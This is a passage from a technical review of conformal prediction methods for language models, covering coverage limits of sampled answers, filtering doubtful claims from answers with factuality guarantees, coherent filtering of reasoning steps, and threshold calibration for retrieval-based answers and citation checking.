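Extra draws help less and less. The failure rate falls from 17.8 percent after 5 draws to only 10.7 percent after 20, because the failures are concentrated in questions that the model can rarely or never answer. If every question had the same chance of success on each draw, the rate after 20 draws would be 0.1 percent. The way answers are judged affects the failure rate even more than the number of draws. When Hu and colleagues judged answers by sentence similarity instead, the smaller model's failure rate after 20 draws was 7.6 percent with a similarity cut-off of 0.7 and 0.4 percent with a cut-off of 0.5.

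On harder questions, this limit can make the usual coverage targets unreachable. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and aimed for 90 percent coverage. Actual coverage was 81 percent on TriviaQA and, on two other sets of factual questions, 53 percent for PopQA and 37 percent for SimpleQA. Each figure equaled the share of questions for which the samples included the right answer. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, produced the right answer for 57 percent of the PopQA questions and still 37 percent of the SimpleQA questions.

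### Questions that calibration left out

*Conformal Language Modeling* counts a prompt with no acceptable sampled answer as a miss. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) instead requires every calibration question to have at least one correct answer among its samples, and assumes the same of every new question.

The method does not need token probabilities. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and gives each answer an uncertainty score, which is low if many samples share its meaning and the other common answers are similar to it. Split conformal prediction then sets the score threshold for including an answer in the set. With ten samples per question and a target error rate of 10 percent, coverage was at least 90 percent for all seven models on all four datasets, and the average set size ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 answers.

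The weak point is the assumption that a new question will have a correct answer among its samples. ConU argues from exchangeability that if all N calibration questions have a correct sample, a new question will lack one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). But this bound holds only if all the calibration questions had a correct sample before any were removed. Suppose 24 of 199 questions have no correct sample and the developer removes them. The threshold then gives 90 percent coverage on questions like the 175 that remain. New questions are not filtered this way, so about 12 percent of them will have no correct sample, and overall coverage will be about 0.88 × 0.90, or 79 percent.

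*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the failed questions and uses them to compute the lowest target the system can meet. In this example, its formula gives 24/200, or 12 percent. The formula leaves out the "+ 1" for the new question, and conformal risk control would require 12.5 percent.

Ordinary split conformal prediction can also calibrate the number of draws, using the number of draws up to the first correct answer as the score. SConU tested this on TriviaQA with four models, and 8.4 to 8.8 percent of test questions had no correct sample, against a target of 10 percent. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) predicts how many draws each prompt needs, so the user can abstain when that number is infinite or too large.

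Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, combine the two kinds of failure in one error budget. They first use a confidence bound to find a number of draws that keeps the share of questions without a correct sample below α, and abstain from the task if even the maximum number is not enough. They then filter the samples, using a second target, β, to limit how often the filter removes every correct answer. The total miss rate is at most α + β − αβ, or 9.75 percent if both targets are 5 percent. On TriviaQA, the five models' average miss rates were between 7.7 and 8.9 percent. The paper states the combined bound as calibration-conditional, but this does not follow from the proof, because the filter uses conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

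SConU also declines questions that look unlike the calibration set. It computes the share of questions on which the model was at least as uncertain as on the new one, counting the new question itself along with the calibration questions, and declines if that share is very small. With a threshold calibrated on psychology questions and a target miss rate of 28 percent, Llama-3.1-8B's miss rate on multiple-choice mathematics questions was 83 percent before SConU declined the outliers and 15 percent afterward. The test detects a shift only if the shift makes the model more uncertain, so it would not screen out questions on a new subject that the model gets wrong with confidence.

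### Choosing from the set

Under the guarantee, the set probably contains an acceptable answer, but someone still has to pick it out. A set is therefore enough when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A radiologist can compare three draft reports with the X-ray, and a person can often tell which of several actions a robot should take. Someone who asks a trivia question, however, usually can't check the answers. An automated system that must return a single answer has no one to choose for it, so Lin and Dong consider sets less suitable for such systems.

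A large set suggests that the model is unsure only if its answers differ in meaning. In SConU's tests on two datasets of open-ended questions, the sets contained eight or nine answers on average. After the researchers merged answers with the same meaning, the average fell to between 1.0 and 1.1, so nearly every set contained only one distinct answer.

Azizi tried adding a label to the set to warn users that the right answer may be missing. If the label counts as correct whenever the answer is missing, average coverage rises to 92 percent. But the system attached the label to 46 percent of questions, and in more than 40 percent of those cases the right answer was among the samples. Azizi also warns that users may trust such sets too much if they take the 90 percent target at face value.

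A system can also choose for the user by returning the least uncertain answer in the set. ConU tested this with five models on three datasets, and accuracy rose 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points over the model's single most likely answer. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on medical exam questions. There, its sets contained a correct answer 91 percent of the time, under the paper's assumption, but the answer picked was correct only 44 percent of the time.

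## Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A biography or a worked solution makes many claims. A system that can only give or withhold the whole text must either let a wrong date through or discard dozens of correct statements along with it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful claims and return the rest as a single answer, so the user has nothing to choose between. (The sentence highlighting for X-ray reports has a similar aim, but it leaves the doubtful sentences in view.)

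### Why a vaguer answer has a larger prediction set

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but not the other way round. Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if a reference, such as the Wikipedia pages on the subject, entails it.

Every answer y then has an implicit prediction set, made up of all the statements that entail it:

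E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

Each answer has a set of statements that entail it. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the reference, so the probability of a correct answer is the set's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the reference. The set for "born in Hodgenville" contains only statements that place the birth in that town. The set for "born in Kentucky" also contains statements that place it elsewhere in the state. Every statement entails an answer that makes no claims, so the set for that answer contains every statement.

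If an answer makes several claims, the reference must entail each of them, so the answer's set is the intersection of the sets for its claims. Deleting a claim removes one condition, so the set can only stay the same or grow. No program could list such a set, but the user sees only one readable answer, and the set is needed only for the proof.

### One threshold for all answers

The procedure has five steps:

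1. Split the answer into short claims.
2. Give each claim a score, where a high score means high confidence.
3. Have a correctness judge label every claim in n calibration answers. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. This is the answer's cut-off, because deleting every claim that scores at or below it removes all the false ones. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible cut-off.
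4. Sort the n cut-offs from smallest to largest. The threshold is the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold and merge the others into a text.

Suppose an answer makes four claims, scored 0.9 (true), 0.7 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.3 (true). The table gives the result at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Scores of the claims kept | Share of them true |
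|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.3 to just under 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.9 or higher | none | – |

The cut-off of 0.6 removes the false claim, which scored 0.6, but also the last true claim, which scored 0.3. Any threshold low enough to keep the true claim would keep the false one too. Keeping the true claim while removing the false one would require a score that ranked the true claim higher.

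With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest cut-off. If that is 0.75 and the same answer comes up in use, the system keeps only the first claim and needlessly deletes the one scored 0.7. A single threshold has to be strict enough for nearly all answers, so it deletes more claims than necessary from most of them.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the judge had labelled the new answer too, so that it had a cut-off of its own. Under exchangeability, the ranking argument for split conformal prediction puts this cut-off at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it is, every false claim in the new answer scores at or below the threshold, and the system deletes them all. That completes the proof, provided that merging true claims gives a true text. (Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims that score exactly at the threshold, so they have to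 assume that no two cut-offs are equal, and they add tiny random numbers to the scores to break ties.)

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the remaining answer contains no false claims. This is much stricter than guaranteeing that 90 percent of claims are true. If each claim in a 30-claim biography were independently true with probability 0.98, only 55 percent of such biographies would contain no errors.

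The guarantee is marginal, like those for single answers, so it may not hold for every subject or group of users. An empty answer counts as correct, as an abstention does in the joint error rate, so the error rate among non-empty answers can be well above α. The remaining claims may also fail to answer the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which applies the filter to answers based on retrieved documents, therefore calls for answers that are useful as well as true.

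### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and merge the claims that remained. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for biographies from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions, and mathematics problems from MATH. The results are from 2024, and GPT-4 made far more mistakes than current models do.

The researchers labelled every claim themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They counted factual and subjective claims as true, and false and unverifiable claims as false.

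The best practical score measures how often the model repeats a claim. To compute this score, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question at temperature 1.0, then rated whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Asking GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim also worked reasonably well. The table gives approximate results for the repetition score.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims removed |
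|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | about 10% |

With a target of 80 percent on FActScore, most biographies lost around half of their claims, so the system was removing parts of answers and not just keeping easy ones whole and emptying hard ones. Some answers did end up empty. One athlete's biography was replaced by a statement that the system was uncertain and advice to try a search engine. Another shrank from a paragraph to the statement that Zelma Wilson was an American architect.

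The share of claims removed can understate how much information an answer loses. When GPT-4 split an answer about a basketball player's draft position into claims, one of them was that he is a person. The filter is very likely to keep such a claim, which counts as much toward the share as the draft position does.

To check the guarantee, the researchers randomly split each dataset 1,000 times into 25 calibration and 25 test answers. Average correctness closely followed the target, as expected, because random splits of one fixed pool make the calibration and test answers exchangeable. The check confirms that the procedure works as proved, but it can't show how well the filter would work on different questions.

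Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Ranking theory predicts 11 points for an 80 percent target and 7 for a 90 percent target. About half of the variance comes from having only 25 test answers, and the rest comes from differences between calibration sets. With 25 calibration answers and an 80 percent target, the true rate of error-free answers has a 9 percent chance of falling below 70 percent.

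### Accepting some false claims

A developer may be content if most of the remaining claims are true. For this case, Mohri and Hashimoto offer partial factuality, in which at least a share *a* of the remaining claims is true with probability at least 1 − α. The answer's cut-off becomes the lowest threshold for which at least that share of its remaining claims is true, both at that threshold and at every higher one.

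The second condition is necessary because deleting a true claim lowers the share of claims that are true. In the example with four claims, a = 0.65 requires no deletions, since the share never falls below 67 percent. With a = 0.75, the complete answer just meets the requirement, but deleting the claim scored 0.3 lowers the share to 67 percent. The cut-off is therefore 0.6 again, so the looser requirement doesn't preserve any more claims.

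Mohri and Hashimoto tried a = 0.7 for the biographies, 0.9 for the search queries and 0.8 for the mathematics problems. With these values the system deleted fewer claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues, who filter claims about images, limit the share of kept claims that are false, averaged across answers, and count an empty answer as zero. With a limit of 10 percent, half of the answers could each have one-fifth of their claims false if the other half had none. This share can also rise with the threshold, as in the example, where it goes from 25 to 33 percent. The basic proof of conformal risk control does not cover a loss that can rise with the threshold.

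### Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it

The entailment argument applies to any change that makes an answer less specific, of which deletion is the most drastic. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which claimed in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

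One method has the model write increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim and score each version. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above a threshold, and deletes the claim only if none does.

To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed a measure of information that doesn't treat all claims alike. They count how many people (or other things of the same kind) a claim could be about:

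information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number in total)

Of the 12.4 million people in Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so the claim "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, and "is a person" fits everyone and scores zero.

Making doubtful claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them for all five models tested, when both methods kept the same amount of information. On biographies, the summary measure of error was 21 percent lower on average with vaguer claims, and 36 percent lower for GPT-5.2. On open-ended questions from 38 subject areas, it was 13 percent lower on average.

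Whether users would prefer the edited answer depends on the model that wrote the original. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals, without knowing which was which. It found the edited answer more useful in 58 cases and the original in 21. But for the 20 answers by GPT-5.2, it preferred the original 12 times and the edited one only 3 times. In many of those cases the original was no less accurate, so the editing only removed detail.

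The method's guarantee is also weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's, because it applies to the share of claims that are wrong rather than to whole answers. The method pools the claims from all calibration answers and treats them as exchangeable. But claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so 50 claims from one biography provide less evidence than 50 claims from different ones. The true error rate may therefore differ from the target by more than the formula implies.

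*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims score highly, instead of editing answers after they are written. It reports that this produces more useful answers than deleting claims does, especially when claims depend on one another.

### Judging claims one at a time

The labelling in step 3 assumes that an answer is correct if each of its claims is true on its own. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* how this can fail. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth and the football figure's year of death. Wikipedia supports each claim, but together they describe a person who never existed.

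To measure how often models mix up people who share a name, Chiang and Lee gave models retrieved Wikipedia passages about ambiguous names and had annotators check 100 biographies from each of three models. The annotators found 94.8 percent of Llama-2-13b-chat's claims supported when a claim could match any person with that name, but only 78.4 percent when all claims that seemed to be about one person had to match the same person's page. For ChatGPT, the figure fell from 98.3 to 92.1 percent. Mix-ups should be rarer in ordinary use, because the names were chosen for their ambiguity and the models are old. But a judge who checks each claim separately would label a biography that combines true claims about different people as wholly true.

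Ambiguous names are only one cause. Chiang and Lee also point to a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is false.

Deleting a false claim can also make the remaining answer misleading. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's problems asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, but GPT-4 chose −7 and 7. The filter deleted that mistake and kept the next claim, that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. That claim is true, but a reader would think the answer to the problem is 0 instead of −15. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that each claim can be judged on its own "independent factuality" and replaces it with a stricter standard for reasoning steps.

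Deleting a claim from a biography may make another claim unclear. For example, one filtered text says that an Indian high jumper pursued his passion for sports "despite his condition", but the filter had removed the claim that he had polio. Goren and colleagues looked for such cases in ten biographies, containing 619 claims, that they had edited with their own method. They found 114 places where one claim relied on another for context, and the editing made the dependent claim unclear in only 4 of them. Outright deletion could make more claims unclear, since it leaves no vaguer version of the claim they rely on.

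One remedy is to split the answer into larger claims. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose claims with just enough context to stand alone, such as which Dick Hanley is meant. The added context has to be brief because each extra detail could also be wrong.

### What merging can add

The proof also assumes that the merged text contains exactly the claims that went into it. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt for mathematics instructed GPT-4 not to reason further, but GPT-4 sometimes did. One problem was to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong, and the filter removed that step. The merged text then included a new equation, i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ = i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is true but does not appear in the original answer.

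The researchers measured correctness from their labels for the separate claims, so they could not tell how often merging the claims introduces an error. Their figures describe the list of remaining claims, not the text that a user would read.

Goren and colleagues checked their merging step, again with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Of 24,446 claims in 500 answers, 95.6 percent came through intact, 2.0 percent lost some detail, 2.1 percent disappeared, and 0.2 percent (46 claims) changed their meaning. Even this last rate matters when the guarantee covers whole answers. If the 46 claims were in 46 different answers, merging would have distorted 9 percent of the answers, nearly all of the 10 percent allowed at α = 0.1. The judge also checked only the existing claims, so the count excludes any new claims that merging added.

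Mohri and Hashimoto describe a method that doesn't need the assumption, though they did not use it in the experiment. For each calibration answer, the system merges the top-scoring claim, then the top two, then the top three, and a judge labels each merged text until one is false. The score of the last claim added becomes the answer's cut-off, and the guarantee then covers the merged text. This method takes much more labelling. GPT-5.2's biographies averaged about 50 claims in Goren and colleagues' tests, so the judge could have to read dozens of overlapping texts for a single biography. Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest an easier precaution, which is to show users the list of remaining claims next to the merged answer.

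## Repairs and tests of claim filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto delete every claim that scores at or below one fixed threshold, which leaves answers free of false claims at the target rate on average. But far more errors can get through on some topics, and meeting a strict target can mean deleting most of an answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) proposes fixes for both problems.

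### A threshold for each kind of question

A developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each topic, but this becomes awkward when topics overlap, or when the relevant feature is a number, such as how often people look up the subject. Cherian and colleagues use a regression instead. As before, a high score means high confidence, and an answer's cut-off c is the highest score of any false claim in it. For a single threshold t, add up this cost over all calibration answers:

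cost = (1 − α)(c − t) if c is above t, and α(t − c) otherwise

With α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low for an answer is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Raising t therefore reduces the total penalty until nine times as many cut-offs lie below t as above it. This happens at the 90th percentile of the cut-offs, which is essentially the threshold split conformal prediction would give.

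The regression makes t a sum of terms, one for each group that an answer belongs to. When the total loss is at its minimum, the nine-to-one balance holds within every group, because otherwise changing that group's term would lower the loss further. The regression must also include the new answer, whose cut-off is unknown. The method tries different values for this cut-off, refits the regression each time, and uses the highest value that is still at or below the fitted threshold.

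A small random adjustment to that threshold makes the probability that no false claim remains exactly 1 − α in each group. This probability is still an average over calibration sets. The guarantee holds even if some groups become more or less common, as long as the answers within each group stay the same.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and a language model labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with monthly views of the subject's page, and errors were more common for people the model had probably read little about. When the threshold varied with page views, the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones, which held the error rate close to its target at every level of popularity.

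The target in this test was loose, since a biography counted as correct with up to three false claims. The scores separated true from false claims too poorly for a stricter target. When the researchers allowed no false claims and let the guaranteed probability of correctness vary so that the filter could keep most of each biography, that probability was rarely above 50 percent.

### Lowering the target to keep more text

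In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo gives a four-sentence answer to a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required. With a 90 percent target, the basic filter deletes nearly all of the answer. Cherian and colleagues' method keeps almost all of it, but with a 63 percent probability that it contains no false claims.

The system chooses that probability before it filters the answer. For each answer in a separate labelled set, the researchers found the smallest α at which the filter kept at least 70 percent of the claims. They then fitted a function that predicts a sufficient α from features such as the question's length and source. The function is designed to overestimate α so that most answers keep at least 70 percent of their claims, and its output always lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The regression for the threshold uses each answer's own α in its loss function instead of a common α.

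To be useful, a stated probability must be accurate at each level, not just on average. In a simulation where the regression had a single constant term, the stated probabilities were right on average but unrelated to how often individual results were correct. Also treating ranges of the stated probability as groups fixes this, because answers labelled 60 to 65 percent then have to be free of false claims 60 to 65 percent of the time.

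The main test used about 4,300 medical questions from four collections. The stated probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent and closely matched the actual rates, and most answers kept at least 70 percent of their claims. But even an accurate label of 63 percent means that more than a third of such answers contain a claim the judge rejected. The reader can't tell which answers those are, and so may have reason to look elsewhere for medical advice.

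The judge was also weak. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled its own claims by checking whether a reference answer supported them, and another language model had written the reference for most questions in one of the collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo counted a true claim as false if the reference left it out, which probably explains some of the deletions.

### Training the score to keep more claims

A better score would let the filter keep more text without lowering the target. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores: how often the model repeats a claim, its stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked about the claim. They chose the weights that kept the most claims in held-out answers.

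Improving the weights is difficult because every change to them also moves the threshold. The researchers show that the fitted threshold depends on only a few calibration answers, the ones whose cut-offs the regression matches exactly. They can therefore calculate how a small change to the weights shifts the threshold, and improve the weights step by step. The data used to improve the weights must be separate from the final calibration set.

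With a 90 percent target on the medical questions, the trained score kept 39 percent of claims on average, a large improvement over the 24 percent kept by the repetition score alone, though the filter still deleted most claims.

Taking the groups into account during training matters. In a simulation, an earlier method that optimised the score for average coverage alone sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest.

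### Steps that rest on other steps

None of this helps when the claims depend on one another. For example, a problem from the MATH dataset gives a table of points on a straight line, with unknowns p and q, and asks for p + q. The table below shows GPT-4's solution and the dependencies between its claims that follow from the algebra.

| Step | Claim | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is −3/2 | – |
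| 2 | The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | – |
| 3 | So −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 |
| 4 | p = 8 | 3 |
| 5 | The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | – |
| 6 | So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 |
| 7 | q = −16.5 (wrong; it is −21.5) | 6 |
| 8 | p + q = −8.5 (wrong) | 4, 7 |

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed step 2 along with the two wrong steps. Every remaining claim is true, but step 3 now sets the slope equal to an expression that no earlier step introduces.

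Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality. A list of claims meets this standard if a reader could deduce each claim from the ones before it, together with the problem and accepted background knowledge. To enforce it, GPT-4o draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that build on it. The filter then works as follows, with a high score meaning low confidence:

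1. For each possible threshold, keep the steps that score at or below it.
2. Delete every step that has lost something it builds on, directly or through other steps. This gives a series of versions of the solution, from empty to complete.
3. For each calibration solution, record the score at which the first version that is not coherently factual appears.
4. Set the threshold from these records by split conformal prediction.

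If the filter rejects step 2 in the example, it also removes steps 3, 4 and 8, but it can keep steps 1, 5 and 6. At α = 0.1, the researchers' filter removed the errors and one true step that none of the remaining steps depended on.

The graph also deals with the problem described earlier, in which the filter deleted GPT-4's wrong pair of integers, −7 and 7, but kept the claim that their sum is 0. That claim technically satisfies the new definition, because it follows from arithmetic. But GPT-4o drew an arrow to it from the step with the wrong integers, so the filter can't keep the claim without that step. The researchers found that such arrows between bad claims were common and improved the results.

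The guarantee holds even with a poor graph if people judge the complete versions during calibration, since the proof needs only exchangeability. Judging every version is a lot of work, so for calibration the researchers had annotators judge one step at a time, assuming the graph was right. They then checked the outcome against people's judgements of whole versions, and the rate of coherent solutions stayed within the predicted bounds.

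On the MATH problems, the filter reached 90 percent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims. However, at α = 0.1, only 64 percent of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

A model can also use its filtered solution as a starting point for a second attempt. GPT-4 made an error in 28 percent of its original solutions. When it filled in the gaps in its own coherently filtered solutions at α = 0.05, the error rate fell to 10 percent, compared with 26 percent when it started from the original filter's output. At α = 0.1, the rates were about 11 percent with coherent filtering and 17 percent with the original filter. These figures come from small samples, since the calibration set had only 50 problems.

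How widely the method applies depends on the quality of the graphs. The researchers judged all ten of the GPT-4o graphs they checked to be adequate, but only four of ten from Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o did poorly on long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, with claims that depended on each other in circles.

### Certifying the opening of a solution

A simple way to do without the graph is to assume that each step depends on all the steps before it. The filter can then keep only an opening stretch of the solution. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this chain as a baseline. On MATH, it kept fewer claims than the real graphs at most target error rates, which is expected when a solution has separate branches. In the example, a doubtful step 2 would remove steps 5 and 6 as well, although neither of them uses it.

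In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) aim to certify the opening steps of a reasoning trace, called a prefix. Their method, CROP, gives each step a risk score, which is higher when confidence is lower, and keeps all steps up to the first one that scores above a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if the kept prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only lengthen the prefix, so the loss never decreases as λ rises. Conformal risk control therefore applies, and CROP uses the highest λ it allows.

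A word problem about Pokémon cards shows why it can be better to discard everything after a mistake. Someone has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model gives the new total as 104, leaving out the 8 lost cards, and this step gets a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. The last four steps calculate 32/104 and get a final answer of 31 percent. They score 0.043 or less, because each is a correct calculation from the wrong total. A filter that applied the same scores and threshold to each step separately would delete the mistake and keep the wrong answer. CROP stopped before the mistake, and a model that continued from there found the correct total of 96 and the correct answer, 33 percent.

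The main comparison was between CROP and a system that uses the same scores but keeps or rejects each solution whole. Both were calibrated at α = 0.05 on two sets of problems with 2,819 solutions in all. On arithmetic expressions, CROP kept 97.2 percent of the steps and the other system kept 95.8 percent. On the GSM8K word problems, they kept 81.6 and 77.9 percent, but the uncertainty was about as large as the difference. Only about one step in 19 was wrong, so whole solutions usually passed and CROP had few rejected solutions from which to recover steps.

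Cheung and colleagues also had four models of up to about 8 billion parameters finish the solutions from the certified openings. They compared this with giving the model only the question, the full solution, or the full solution only if the rival system accepted it. CROP beat the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and lost by about 1 point in the other three. Llama did worse with CROP on both datasets. One reason may be that a Llama model had written the original solutions, and models tend to repeat their own mistakes.

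For solutions that were originally wrong, the models' accuracy depended heavily on where CROP cut the solution. When CROP stopped at or before the first error, accuracy was 20 to 22 points higher than with the full solution. When it let an error through, accuracy was 20 points lower than if the model had started again from the question. The guarantee limits how often an error gets through across all solutions, including those without errors, so it gives little information about how well the method works on the wrong ones.

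### Answers written from retrieved documents

Many systems now look up documents before they answer, which reduces false claims but does not eliminate them. In March 2026, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested the original filter on such answers. The study used 13 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. The tasks were biographies of 601 people from FActScore, MATH problems, and search queries from Natural Questions. The models received a suitable reference text for each question, so retrieval errors did not affect the results.

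The study examined how often filtered answers were still useful. The usual measure counts empty answers as correct, so if 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim, the score is 90 percent. The study adds the non-empty rate, here 60 percent, and the share of non-empty answers without false claims, here 50 out of 60, or 83 percent.

A true answer can pass both of these measures and still be useless, such as "The Titanic was a ship" in response to a question about when it sank. The study also measured sufficient correctness, for which a model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each answer contained enough correct information to answer the question. A conditional version divides this rate by the share of answers that were sufficient before filtering, to separate the filter's damage from shortcomings in the original answers. The paper reports that the conditional rate always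 equalled or exceeded the plain one, but this would be true of any filter, because dividing by a share no greater than 1 cannot lower the rate.

At strict targets, the filter kept few true claims whichever score it used, and it left many answers empty. Larger models did not reliably give better scores. When models rated their confidence in each claim, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. Asking for a number instead of yes or no, averaging several ratings, and showing the scoring model the reference text all helped.

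For biographies, entailment models matched or beat the language models, despite being even smaller. An entailment model estimates whether one text supports another. The best was a version of DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, which compared each claim with the whole reference text. But on the mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because a list of relevant facts does not directly entail the steps of a calculation.

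The paper reports a more than hundredfold reduction in computation, but its estimates for processing 2,000 tokens once give a factor of 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67 compared with Qwen3-8B. If the larger models rate every claim five times and average the ratings, as they did in other parts of the study, the factors rise to about 150 and 330. Either way, a developer with good reference texts has little reason to use a large scoring model on factual questions. The result does not apply to answers without references, because an entailment model then has nothing to compare the claims with.

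Most of the study's labels came from gpt-5-nano. On 200 claims, two graduate students each agreed with the model's labels about 77 percent of the time, and with each other only 73 percent of the time. The model's labels are thus about as reliable as either student's, but labels this uncertain are weak support for a guarantee that an entire answer contains no false claims.

### Calibrating on mistakes that are too easy

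The same study also tested calibration on examples from another model. The researchers set thresholds on 50 examples with claims by GPT-4, which Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, and used them to filter answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, especially on the mathematics problems. Filtering with some of the entailment scores still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and this result did not hold for Llama or SmolLM2. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled the others, so the change of judge may account for some of the shortfall.

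Another test imitated a model misled by irrelevant material. The researchers left the reference texts unchanged and replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. Gpt-5-nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it rated as mistakes it could plausibly make. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of planted claims grew, and on mathematics problems it fell rapidly even at 10 percent. Such falls are likely when an answer counts as correct only if every claim left in it is true, because each planted claim is another chance for a false one to get through the filter.

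When false claims were also planted in the calibration answers, the filter met its target again, provided they were at least as common there as in the test answers. But the threshold became so strict that many more answers were left empty. Hu and Su found that calibrating language models under peer pressure similarly restored the guarantee, but the system then rarely acted on its own.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how lenient a threshold becomes when the mistakes used for calibration are too easy to detect. They studied AI research assistants that answer questions with citations to scientific papers. A checking model with 3 billion parameters estimates the probability that the cited passage supports the sentence, and the system flags the citation for human review if that probability is at or below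 the threshold.

The calibration set here consists only of unsupported citations. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the system flags a new unsupported citation with probability at least 1 − α.

The researchers took 1,375 calibration examples from a dataset of questions about research papers and paired each answer with a passage from the same paper that did not support it. Most of these mismatches were easy to spot, and their average score was 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90 percent of them. The researchers then applied this threshold to 71 harder cases from another dataset, where the passage is about the right subject but contradicts the claim. These cases had an average score of 0.50, and the system caught only 37 percent of them. Setting the threshold to catch 98 percent of the easy mismatches raised this to 61 percent.

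The threshold had to rise to 0.83 to catch 90 percent of the hard cases. At that level the system would flag about 46 percent of all citations by the research assistants, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 percent before. In a review article with 200 citations, a person would have to check about 92 instead of 5 to 12. Goo and colleagues consider the contradicted claims close to a worst case, so the right threshold for ordinary use probably lies between the old one and 0.83. It depends on the mistakes each assistant makes, so they advise developers to recalibrate on their own assistant's output.

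Their instructions are to label at least 200 flagged citations, which would not work if taken literally. Every citation that the old threshold flags has a score of 0.42 or less, so a new threshold calculated from those citations could never be higher than 0.42. The sample has to include unflagged citations too, and about 200 citations in the whole sample need to turn out to be unsupported.

The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 to 18 percent on the same answers, depending on the model used to check them. If the true share lies in that range, someone would have to label roughly 1,100 to 6,700 randomly sampled citations by hand to find 200 unsupported ones.

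## KnowNo: a robot that asks when several actions look plausible

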